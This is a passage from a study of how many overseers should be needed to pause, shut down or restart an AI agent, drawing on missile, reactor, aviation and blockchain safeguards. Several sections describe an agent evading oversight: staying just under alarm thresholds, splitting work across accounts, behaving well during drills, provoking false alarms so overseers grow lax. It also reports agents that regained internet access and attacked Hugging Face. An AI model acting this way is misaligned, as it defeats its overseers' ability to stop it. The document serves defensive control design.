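A single launch vote starts a timer. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required the timer to run long enough for other centres to notice the vote and inhibit it. The minimum was 30 minutes for some missile systems and six hours for another. Any crew that saw signs of a launch command without receiving a genuine order had to start inhibiting it immediately. Wiese says one crew cannot launch by itself, but the timer suggests that this depends on another crew being there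 to cancel the vote.

The 1996 rules therefore required at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. If only one could, the crews had to lock the missile in a safe position or switch to special procedures. Under those procedures, the remaining centre normally gave up its launch codes and kept only the code for inhibiting, so a lone crew could stop a launch but not start one. The Air Force allowed an exception at high levels of readiness, presumably because it then feared being unable to launch more than it feared a rogue crew.

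When a missile crew is silent, the vote passes to someone else, and the silence doesn't count as a vote either way. Crews must send the missiles a stand-down order every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If they miss a prompt by ten minutes, the missiles start listening for launch commands from an aircraft, but they do not launch by themselves.

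An AI company could borrow both ideas. If two of the hospital agent's three overseers stop responding, the third could keep the power to halt the agent but lose the power to give it new permissions. The absent overseers' votes could then pass to trained substitutes.

### What the missile record can prove

Nobody has launched an American nuclear missile without authorisation, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. With no events in about 60 years, a standard 95% confidence limit allows a true rate as high as one every 20 years. No president has ordered a Minuteman attack, so crews have shown that they will launch when ordered only in tests and exercises. Sagan concluded that the military had been less successful during the Cold War than people knew, though more successful than they should have expected.

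*No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that a launch centre in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes in October 2010. The Air Force said the public was never in danger. A second centre with the power to block a launch is useful in such an outage only if the same fault does not cut it off too.

The Fletcher Committee also worried about shared faults in people. It warned against treating people in similar surroundings as statistically independent, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts. It described the two-person requirement as a rule of thumb, because nobody knew how easily people might collude. It thought two people might be too few when 50 missiles could be launched at once. It also recommended a barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch.

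They were equally skeptical of very small calculated probabilities. If each of four officers had a one in 1,000 chance of going rogue, multiplying would put the chance of all four doing so at one in a trillion. The committee's reasoning about equipment also applies to the officers. The chance that the analysts have overlooked the worst way to fail is probably far larger than one in a trillion.

### Sensors that vote

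A nuclear reactor has a protection system that *trips* it, or shuts it down automatically, when instruments detect trouble. Several separate sensors measure each important quantity, such as pressure. Each sensor and its electronics form a *channel*, and each channel votes on whether to trip the reactor. Refineries and chemical plants have similar systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as established examples of emergency shutdown.

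Engineers call the missed-stop rate of such a system its *probability of failure on demand*, meaning the chance that it fails to trip when it should. They call a false stop a *spurious trip*, and usually count spurious trips per year.

A broken sensor stays broken until somebody finds the fault, whereas an overseer's lapse can be temporary. Suppose that each channel develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years and that staff test it once a year. The chance that a channel is broken rises from zero just after a test to about 2% just before the next, so it averages about 1%. If either of two channels can trip the reactor, the system fails only while both are broken. The average chance of this is a third of 2% squared, or about 0.013%.

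Suppose also that each channel sends a false signal about once in ten years and takes a day to repair. Under 1-of-2, every false signal trips the reactor, so the operators can expect a spurious trip every five years. Under 2-of-3, a spurious trip requires a second channel to send a false signal while the first is still faulty, which would happen about once in 6,000 years.

That figure is too optimistic because some faults affect every channel. A flood, a badly written maintenance procedure or a software error can cause a *common-cause failure*. The *beta factor* is the proportion of a channel's failures that affect all the channels together. The table uses illustrative failure rates to compare fully independent channels with channels that have a beta factor of 5%.

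| Votes needed to trip | Fails on demand, independent | Fails on demand, beta 5% | Years between spurious trips, independent | Years between spurious trips, beta 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.013% | 0.062% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 1.95% | 18,000 | 200 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.04% | 0.086% | 6,100 | 190 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0008% | 0.051% | 3,000 | 190 |

If channels fail independently, moving from 2-of-3 to 2-of-4 makes a failure to trip 50 times less likely. If 5% of channel failures have a common cause (a beta factor of 5%), the same change cuts the failure rate by less than half. A fifth channel would then do almost nothing, because common causes alone produce a failure rate of 0.05%. Shared judgements set a minimum on the hospital panel's error rate in the same way. Engineers respond similarly, by looking for channels that differ in design or measure different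 quantities.

Software makes the problem harder because identical digital channels can all contain the same hidden design defect, even after careful testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that such a defect can disable a safety function or trigger it when it isn't needed.

### Why 2-of-3 and 2-of-4 became common

A 1-of-2 system rarely misses a danger, but one faulty channel can shut down the plant. A 2-of-2 system rarely trips without cause, but fails to trip when needed about twice as often as a single channel. A 2-of-3 system is the smallest in which one bad channel can neither force a trip nor prevent one, and for the same reason a 2-of-3 panel is the smallest that can withstand one compromised overseer.

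The fourth channel is mostly there so that staff can take one out for testing or repair while the reactor runs and still have three live. They must decide how to count the missing channel. If they *trip* it, it counts as a permanent vote to shut down, so one more vote is enough and the other three become a 1-of-3 system. If they *bypass* it, it has no vote, and the other three become a 2-of-3 system.

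The B&W Owners Group, which represents companies that operate reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, concluded in an analysis on file with the NRC that 2-of-3 logic is safer overall than tripping the missing channel, which leaves 1-of-3. The group argued that 2-of-3 trips reliably when needed and also tolerates a false signal, whereas under 1-of-3 a single false signal shuts the reactor down.

At the table's illustrative rates, with a beta factor of 5%, the 1-of-3 arrangement fails on demand 0.050% of the time and the 2-of-3 arrangement 0.086%. Bypassing the channel reduces reliability by less than 0.04 percentage points but increases the expected time between spurious trips from about three and a half years to about 190 years.

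An unnecessary shutdown is also a hazard, because it disturbs the plant and requires other safety equipment to work. The NRC's *Issue 112* considers a proposal to test channels in Westinghouse reactors every three months instead of every month. Less testing would raise the risk of a core melt after a failed trip but lower the risk of one after an inadvertent trip, because staff can cause a false signal when they test a channel.

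Many plants now test a channel in bypass, according to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a supplier's fact sheet, and the NRC allows this for a limited time because the added risk is very small. In one design the NRC has considered, key-operated bypass switches make a 2-of-4 system work as 2-of-3 during a test.

An AI company that copied this practice and ignored an absent overseer's vote could miss more dangerous cases. Suppose the hospital agent has four overseers, any two of whom can halt it. When all four are present, they miss 2.7% of dangerous cases. If one goes on holiday and the company ignores that overseer's vote, two of the remaining three must vote to stop, and the miss rate rises to 10.4%. If the company instead counts the absence as a vote to stop, any one of the remaining three can halt the agent.

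The choice of rule matters far more here than in the reactor because overseers who miss 20% of dangers are much less reliable than sensors that fail 1% of the time. The cutoff between the two rules is the same as before, so if a missed stop is more than about 140 times as bad as a false one, the company should let any one of the remaining three overseers halt the agent, which the reactor operators avoid doing with their sensors.

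### The cord that usually doesn't stop the line

People often cite Toyota's assembly lines as places where any worker can stop production. Workers can pull a rope, the *andon cord*, when they notice a defect or fall behind. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), the pull calls a team leader, who has until the vehicle reaches a fixed position to solve or contain the problem. The line stops at that position only if the leader has not succeeded.

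Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that Toyota's delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the workstations in step when the line does halt, so fewer false stops occur and each one causes less disruption.

Pulling the cord is like casting a lone Minuteman launch vote, because each takes effect after a delay unless somebody intervenes. An off-switch could work the same way. One overseer's vote would start a ten-minute timer, and the agent would halt when it ran out unless both colleagues had reviewed the case and voted to continue. If everyone answers, the result is the same as under a 2-of-3 rule. If a colleague is asleep, the first overseer's vote is enough to halt the agent. Silence counts as a vote to halt only after somebody has raised an alarm, so one absent person does not shut down a quiet system. The delay is acceptable only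 when the harm would develop slowly.

How often workers pull the cord varies widely between plants. The BBC reported about 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Gemba Academy, a training company, puts the Kentucky figure at 5,000 a day, citing the plant's virtual tour. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different kinds of call. Either way, the gap between the Toyota and Ford plants is probably too large to be explained by a difference in defects.

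Lean Blog attributes the difference to trust and fear. Its article *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) reports that even Toyota had to overcome fear in Kentucky, where the executive Fujio Cho was surprised to find workers afraid to pull the cord. Pull counts alone cannot show how many defects the Ford workers let through. But a company whose overseers almost never raise an alarm should find out whether they see nothing wrong or fear the reaction.

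The emergency-stop button on a machine is closer to a true any-single stop. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. The standard treats the button as an addition to guards and other protection, because a person may not reach it in time.

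### Either pilot can abandon a landing

Airlines have measured how often flight crews use their power to stop a landing. An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft comes in too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits. Company policy then normally requires the crew to *go around*, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Crews typically learn that either pilot can call a go-around until the thrust reversers deploy after touchdown (Premium on Safety, 2020).

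Flight crews rarely abandon unstable approaches, even though either of two people can stop the landing. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are therefore unstable, and crews abandon about 120 of these and land the other 3,880.

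Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the report behind that announcement, investigated why, using a survey of 2,340 pilots. Some recalled a go-around, and others an unstable approach they had continued. Pilots considered the official criteria unrealistic, underestimated the risks of landing accidents, and communicated poorly in the cockpit when deciding. Managers also seemed uninterested. Only 164 of the 880 visits to their survey produced a completed response, even though it was shorter than the pilots' survey.

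One study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. But just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so a rule requiring go-arounds only after unstable approaches would not have covered those landings, even if pilots had always obeyed it.

Nearly all of the 3,880 landings end safely, so they are not all missed stops. Go-arounds also carry risks, and flight crews report that about one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, following the policy in all 3,880 cases would have led to nearly 400 more such outcomes. Blajev and Curtis say a crew should go around only when landing would be riskier, and they suspect that some industry guidance encourages go-arounds when the risk is very low.

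The pilots are in effect using a higher threshold than their companies' written one. Some of that may be good judgement and some overconfidence, and we can't tell from a compliance rate how much is which. Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic criteria, automatic alerts, and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. All three would suit an off-switch. If the hospital company lists dozens of events that require a halt and most turn out to be harmless, its overseers will probably learn to ignore the whole list, including the few entries that matter.

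The 3% figure also suggests that drills can overstate how often an overseer will act. One who halts the agent in 16 of 20 exercises may do so much less often on an ordinary working day, when halting it delays other people's work and the alarm is probably false.

### Permission to stop on the Deepwater Horizon

*Stop-work authority* gives every worker the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. BP and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, both had such policies when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the rig on April 20, 2010. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

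Earlier that day the crew had lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether it was sealed. Pressure built up again in the drill pipe, which they should have recognized as a sign that the seal had failed, but they settled on a harmless explanation and carried on. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that trying to bleed off the pressure at the end of the test would probably have revealed the connection to the oil reservoir.

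The crew's authority to stop was of little use once they had explained away the evidence. They needed another test more than another vote, because a lower voting threshold helps only if at least one person remains alarmed. The engineer and the safety colleague do something similar when they decide that a backup job explains the credentials.

Giving everyone the authority to stop can also shift blame onto workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) discusses how stop-work authority affects workers' liability under the offshore safety rules. An employer may find it easier to blame a worker who could have stopped the job than to fix the reasons nobody did. An overseer who has a vote but no time to read the logs could be blamed in the same way.

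### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. An added guard may cause a *common-mode error*, for example by helping attackers from inside. Guards may fall into *social shirking*, also called diffusion of responsibility. And the organisation may *overcompensate* by taking more risks because it feels well protected. An AI company would overcompensate if it gave its agent access to more patient records because it had hired two more overseers.

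*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) restates a simple model of shirking that Sagan used. One guard working alone is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and the force succeeds if at least one guard does. Two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83%, four are 76% and five are 56%. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness is zero, and so is the force's.

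Bunn agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as independent parts but thinks a collapse to zero is implausible. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, five guards reach 99%. Nobody has published data that could settle which version is right, and Bunn points out that the answer may differ between facilities and cultures.

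He also gives reasons why more guards can help. Guards who think they would lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stay and fight. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among 20 might make little difference. A larger group also makes a two-person rule possible for critical tasks, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. But adding guards in a hurry can mean longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs.

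Shirking does more damage to an off-switch that needs a quorum than to Sagan's guards, because only one guard has to succeed. In his version of the model, three overseers would each catch 45% of dangers. If any one of them could stop the system, together they would still catch 83%, but a 2-of-3 rule would catch only 43%, far below the 75% that one person would catch alone. Even with Bunn's mildest multiplier of 0.95, a 2-of-3 panel would catch about 75%, so a loss of only 5% per added person would cancel the panel's advantage in catching dangers, though it would still make fewer false stops.

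Bunn proposes measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already stage. But the guards know when a test is happening, and he expects this to hide some of the shirking. An AI company can do better by mixing unannounced drills into ordinary reviews and comparing overseers who think they are alone with overseers who know that others are watching.

### Where the comparison with a reactor fails

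Engineers can test a system that shuts down a plant at high pressure, because they decide in advance which pressure is dangerous and can feed the system a false high reading to see whether it trips. In a study published by the NRC, an automated platform fed simulated plant conditions to a digital protection system and recorded when it sent a trip signal, so researchers could estimate its probability of failure on demand. Nobody can do the same for "the agent is becoming dangerous", because there is no agreed quantity to measure. Two overseers with identical logs can disagree about whether an agent collecting credentials is carrying out an attack or making a backup, and even afterwards it may be unclear who was right.

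Plant engineers also usually know what a trip should do. For an AI, Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents need different interventions. Blocking one account may deal with a customer misusing a model, while an agent that has escaped from its test environment may require several organisations to act together. Unlike two pressure sensors, overseers can agree that something is wrong and still vote for different interventions.

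The most important difference is that pressure in a reactor rises regardless of where the trip point is set. An agent that knows its overseers will react if it collects 50 credentials in a day can stop at 49, or spread the work over several accounts so that no overseer sees the whole pattern. It may also behave well whenever it recognises a drill, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

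A dangerous agent could exploit the overseers' fear of false stops. By causing a harmless alarm every few days, it could teach them to expect a backup job behind every warning, and perhaps persuade the company to raise the threshold from one vote to two. The Fletcher Committee wanted a study of how launch officers respond to continued false alarms, but it did not have to consider alarms caused deliberately by the system being controlled. An AI can partly control its overseers' false-alarm rate, so a company should investigate what caused a run of false stops before it makes the agent harder to stop.

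## Setting different rules for pausing, shutting down and restarting

A company troubled by false stops can limit what a single vote does instead of raising the threshold. Any overseer could then pause the hospital agent, but nobody could shut it down alone. The main reason to let one overseer pause it is speed.

### How quickly each rule can act

A stop that comes an hour late may be as bad as no stop, and the calculations so far have ignored delay. Suppose each of the three overseers takes 20 minutes on average to answer an alert, and their response times are independent and exponentially distributed. This means that however long someone has gone without answering, their chance of answering in the next minute is the same. The first response then takes 20/3 minutes on average, the second another 20/2, and the third another 20.

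| Rule | Average time until enough overseers answer | Chance that enough answer within 10 minutes | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-single stop (1-of-3) | 6.7 minutes | 78% | 0.1% |
| Quorum stop (2-of-3) | 16.7 minutes | 34% | 2.8% |
| Unanimous stop (3-of-3) | 36.7 minutes | 6% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-5 | 9 minutes | 65% | 0.05% |

The two middle columns assume that everyone is reachable and votes to stop. The last column assumes that each overseer is reachable 90% of the time. If the agent could copy the patient database in ten minutes, a 2-of-3 rule would usually be too slow even if all three overseers wanted to stop it.

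Absence also makes missed stops more common. An overseer who catches 80% of dangers but is reachable only 90% of the time catches 72%. Missed stops then rise from 0.8% to 2.2% under any-single stop, and from 10.4% to 19.1% under 2-of-3. Real absences tend to coincide. If a phone outage cuts off all three overseers 1% of the time, they will be unable to order a stop at least 1% of the time under any voting rule.

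Over 1,000 reviews with danger in 1% of them, however, any-single stop produces about 134 more false stops than 2-of-3 and acts ten minutes sooner in about ten dangerous cases. Leaving aside the dangers that 2-of-3 misses altogether, the faster rule is better only if a ten-minute delay in a dangerous case does more harm than about 13 false stops.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 52 emergency blockchain interventions with verified timings. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of key holders could act and 60 to 90 minutes for a designated committee. Full votes took days or weeks. Some of the key-holder groups needed several signatures, so these figures compare kinds of institution more than numbers of votes required. They suggest that finding and convening a committee takes longer than the 20-minute example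 allows.

### One vote to pause, more to decide

A staged rule for the hospital agent could work like this:

1. Any overseer can pause the agent at once.
2. While it is paused, all three inspect it. They can read the full logs, open the backup job's configuration and phone the person who wrote it.
3. They vote again within a fixed time. Two votes shut the agent down, and two votes to resume lift the pause.
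4. After a shutdown, restarting the agent takes at least two votes.

Suppose inspection raises each overseer's detection rate from 80% to 95% and cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, and that the second votes are independent of the first. The first step fails to pause 0.8% of dangerous agents. The second vote wrongly releases 0.7% of the dangerous agents that were paused, so the staged rule fails to shut down about 1.5% of dangerous agents. It pauses a harmless agent in 14.3% of reviews but shuts one down in only 0.004%, or about once in 64 years of daily reviews.

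For the next table, we again assume that danger is present in 1% of reviews and that a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false shutdown. We also assume that pausing a harmless agent is a tenth as bad as shutting it down.

| Rule for three overseers | Missed stops | Harmless agents paused | Harmless agents shut down | Loss per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes shut down, no pause | 10.4% | none | 0.7% | 1,047 |
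| One vote shuts down, no pause | 0.8% | none | 14.3% | 221 |
| One vote pauses, two shut down | 1.5% | 14.3% | 0.004% | 166 |
| One vote pauses, one keeps it off | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 100 |

At this ratio of harm between a missed stop and a false shutdown, requiring one vote to confirm a shutdown is better than requiring two. A pause is evidence of danger, and raises the chance of it from 1% to 6.6%. If one overseer is still alarmed after the inspection and two are satisfied, the chance is 1.7%, which justifies keeping the agent off when a missed stop is more than about 59 times as bad as a false shutdown. All three overseers must therefore agree before the agent resumes.

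However, one compromised overseer could then keep the agent off for good. Having five overseers largely solves this problem. If any one of them can pause the agent but keeping it off takes two, no single overseer can block a restart, and the loss falls to about 26 units, compared with 90 for a 2-of-5 rule without a pause. This arrangement also pauses the agent in 22.6% of harmless reviews.

These results depend on what the overseers learn from the inspection. If the three overseers learned nothing and voted again with their original accuracy, the rule requiring two votes to shut down would miss 11.1% of dangers, slightly more than a 2-of-3 rule with no pause. It does about as badly if the inspection is usually excellent but the agent has hidden the evidence from everyone in 10% of dangerous cases. A company therefore has little reason to adopt a staged rule unless it can say what its overseers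 would look at during a pause.

### When the quorum doesn't meet

Suppose the evaluator pauses the agent and is still alarmed, the engineer wants to restart it, and the safety colleague is on a plane, so neither side has two votes. With the response times and absences above, both of the evaluator's colleagues answer within an hour only 73% of the time, and both eventually answer only 81% of the time. Deadlocks like this will happen often enough that the rule has to specify what happens next.

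The agent could resume automatically, stay off, or come back with fewer permissions. If a missed stop is more than about 14 times as bad as a false shutdown, the pause alone is enough reason to keep the agent off rather than let it resume. Automatic resumption also lets a compromised overseer get a dangerous agent running again just by not answering.

Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and deposits it to help run the Ethereum network, made the opposite choice. A committee could pause parts of its system, but Lido explains that they resumed automatically unless token holders voted to extend the pause. This suits a service where the committee itself might be corrupt, because the worst such a committee can do is lock up customers' money for a while. Lido capped the committee's pauses at 14 days to limit that harm.

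Lido's method for setting the length of its pauses is worth copying. Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* set the pause at twice the voting time plus one day. Voting took five days, so the pause lasted 11. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the replacement, which starts with a 21-day pause. That allows about ten days for two consecutive votes, four for a compulsory delay, and seven for analysis and coordination. Both pauses leave time for a second vote if the first fails. If the hospital's overseers need two hours to inspect the agent and an hour to answer, allowing for two rounds plus a spare hour gives a pause of seven hours.

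When the seven hours run out, trained substitutes should vote in place of the absent overseers. The agent should stay off until they decide, so that it doesn't restart just because the deadline has passed.

Governments may need a stricter limit on themselves. Perez proposes that an official order to interrupt an AI should expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. Temporary powers tend to persist. Elem and Talmon point to Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

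The power to pause shouldn't expire while the system is running. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, built some of its pools so that nobody could pause them after a set date. Elem and Talmon recount that when an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. The attack succeeded in the pools that could no longer be paused.

### Starting again

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how a restart can go wrong. On July 5, the company opened a security incident after its agents overloaded an internal package server. Staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed the cyber evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board by July 8. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

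An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about this or didn't understand what it meant, so they fixed the damage they could see. Requiring more votes to restart might not have helped unless one of the voters knew about the May sighting. A restart vote should require a written explanation of what caused the stop, and the company should ask everyone who reported a related problem whether the explanation fits what they saw.

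After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then considered each workload separately, and some resumed under new controls while others waited for changes, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process with another model. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Restarting in parts limits the effect of each wrong decision and lets the overseers learn from the first part before voting on the next.

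Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence is required.

Lido has different rules for approving, pausing and resuming deposits. Four of six guardians must sign before a deposit goes ahead, any one guardian can pause deposits, and only the contract's owner can lift the pause, according to Lido's *DepositSecurityModule*. The designers feared that guardians might collude with the firms receiving the money. They also proposed spacing deposits out, so that one honest guardian has time to object before much money has gone. Equivalent rules for the hospital agent would require two signatures for any export of patient records and limit each export to a few hundred patients.

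The person who paused the agent shouldn't be able to lift the pause alone. If they could, an angry manager or a persuasive agent would need to sway only one person. Requiring a second person does make it less convenient to undo an obviously mistaken pause.

### Limits on pausing, and protection for those who pause

An overseer who can pause the agent alone can do so repeatedly. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens*, a 2021 design for digital currencies, addresses this problem by lifting every freeze after a deadline and then forbidding another for some time. This would be a bad idea for an AI, because a compromised overseer could use up the pause on a false alarm, and then nobody could pause the agent until the ban on new pauses ended.

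It is safer to limit each overseer's use of the pause switch than to limit the switch itself. Lido lets a committee pause each contract only once before token holders must reappoint it. An honest overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate would use up a single pause in about three weeks of daily reviews, so the hospital needs a looser limit. A limit of five pauses in 30 days would stop a saboteur within a week and restrict an honest overseer in only about one month in 300. An overseer who reaches the limit should still vote but need a colleague's agreement to pause again.

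Any limit on pauses has the drawback that an overseer with only one left may save it for something worse. The company should count only pauses that the inspection found groundless toward the limit, and should review the limit whenever an overseer reaches it.

Even with no saboteur, most pauses will involve a harmless agent, just as most halts do under any-single stop. A manager who judges overseers by whether their pauses turned out to be necessary will conclude that they are all bad at the job. It makes more sense to judge them by whether the evidence at the time justified an inspection. Perez describes laws in California and Connecticut that forbid AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. Those laws cover reporting rather than pausing, so the company should promise in writing to protect people who pause in good faith as well.

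OpenAI's new procedure takes some of the burden off the individual. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, unlike in June, doubt leads to a pause. But someone still has to carry out the pause, and OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a fast agent could have an hour to act before it is paused. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

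### When a pause is expensive

Much of the staged rule's appeal depends on the assumption that a pause does a tenth as much harm as a shutdown. If a pause does more than about half as much harm, the version that requires two votes to shut down leads to greater losses than letting any single overseer stop the agent with no pause stage. An agent that schedules backups can wait seven hours, but stopping one that checks drug doses in an emergency department for that long may do nearly as much harm as stopping it for good.

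Elem and Talmon's cost model multiplies the damage rate by the time taken to contain an attack, but treats the disruption from the intervention as a single shock, however long the intervention lasts. That may be reasonable for a trading platform, but in a hospital the harm from a pause probably grows faster than its length, as staff run out of workarounds.

The best remedy is to make a pause less disruptive before anyone needs it. Perez proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service without the AI, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. A hospital that can do this can let one overseer pause its agent. Otherwise, it should probably require two votes for a full pause and let a single overseer take only a milder measure.

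Pausing can also leave work half done. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six common open-source frameworks, which run a model's tool calls and connect them into an agent. Five could hold an action until a person approved it, but in all five, a parallel action could still go ahead during the pause. Suppose the hospital agent tries to delete an account and email a file at the same moment. A person who pauses the run to consider the deletion may find that the email has already been sent.

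Khan then ran live models on unmodified frameworks and found such leaks in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap didn't matter unless an attacker planted instructions that exploited it. Resuming caused a different fault in some frameworks, which repeated an action they had already completed before the pause. The repeat could be a nuisance, as with a calendar entry, or dangerous, as with a drug order.

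Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. The gate holds all actions during a pause, discards rejected ones and recognises repeats. It added only about a millisecond per action, so the delay does not justify leaving it out. The gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

Delegated work is harder to pause because the agent that receives it may not stop when asked. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent systems and finds that one common protocol for passing tasks between agents doesn't guarantee that an attempted cancellation will succeed, while another lets the receiver ignore the request. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping a record, which the agents can't edit, of everything each agent has started, delegated or scheduled. Overseers need this record to stop the affected work without interrupting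 unrelated tasks, and they can use it to decide what to check before restarting.

### Stopping part of what the AI does

The company can stop short of a full pause by slowing the agent down, taking away some of its permissions or replacing it with an earlier version. Commercial products already offer some of these choices. A Salesforce product that Axios describes can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account.

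In the earlier calculation, one stop vote against two votes to continue justifies a full stop when a missed stop is at least 140 times as bad as a false one. If a false partial stop is c times as bad as a false full stop, and a partial stop prevents a fraction e of the harm that a full stop would, the cutoff for a partial stop is 140 × c/e. For example, if c is 0.1 and e is 0.5, one vote justifies a partial stop from a ratio of 28, but a full stop only above about 250. Between those ratios, a single stop vote should trigger only the partial stop.

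*Throttling*, or slowing the AI down, gives the overseers time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If everything the hospital agent does slowed that much, copying the database would take about 17 hours instead of ten minutes, long enough for three overseers to answer and inspect it. But throttling doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as sending a single password to an outsider.

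Removing permissions is better when the overseers know which ability is dangerous. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls this "narrowing". The agent continues from the same point with fewer permissions, and every system that checks permissions must receive the change. The hospital could block access to new credentials and let backups continue. However, an agent may reach the same result through another tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests agreeing in advance, by contract, to narrow an agent's scope where terminating it would cause serious loss. The parties then at least avoid arguing about this during the emergency.

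A useful way to choose the remaining permissions is by their effect on risk. During a pause, *Axient*, a design for a trading system, blocks operations that increase risk but still allows those that reduce it, such as closing a position. A hospital agent could likewise be allowed to finish restoring a damaged file but not to open a new connection. Someone has to sort the operations beforehand, and some will be hard to classify.

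If an update introduced the fault, returning to an earlier version keeps the service running. This fails if the earlier version has the same fault. It can also fail if the earlier version loads the suspect agent's notes and continues with the same plan. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that saved instructions and altered settings can outlast the run that created them. The company should therefore also restore the memory from before the trouble, even though some legitimate work will be lost.

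Blockchain interventions give some support to narrow measures. Elem and Talmon found that actions aimed at one account or feature contained incidents at least as often as those that froze a whole system, and were slightly faster at the median. But people presumably choose a narrow measure when they know exactly where the problem is, and overseers of a misbehaving agent often won't know this.

### Missed check-ins as votes to stop

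A company can also have the agent stop when overseers go silent, as a dead man's switch does, even if nobody has raised an alarm. With three overseers who are each reachable 90% of the time, a rule that halts the agent whenever one misses a daily check-in would halt it about 99 times a year. Requiring two missed check-ins on the same day would reduce this to about ten times a year, and requiring all three would reduce it to about once every three years. If check-ins were hourly, the rule requiring all three would halt the agent almost nine times a year.

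Frequent check-ins are more practical when missing one has milder consequences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips without a current licence could still perform a basic set of safe actions. Similarly, the hospital agent could lose its power to export records after one missed check-in, be limited to safe operations after two, and halt after three. A phone network failure would then reduce the service in stages before stopping it.

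Lido instead uses check-ins to remove people who have stopped paying attention. A committee that misses its deadline loses the power to pause, and only token holders can restore it. At the hospital, this rule would also leave fewer people able to stop the agent, so the company would need to appoint a substitute the same day. Lido's initial interval of a year would be far too long for an AI that could do harm within hours.

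Lido's check-in is also a drill, because members have to use the same keys and signing process as in a real emergency. When they pause something, the software checks that the pause took effect and cancels the transaction if it didn't. An AI company can go further by running the controlled shutdown drills that TechTarget recommends, timing the response and confirming that the agent's credentials no longer work. It should then practise the restart with one overseer missing and a half-finished task to sort out. The 20 minutes and the 90% used here are only examples, and a company finds its own figures by running drills.

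## Checking whether the AI has reason to accept the stop

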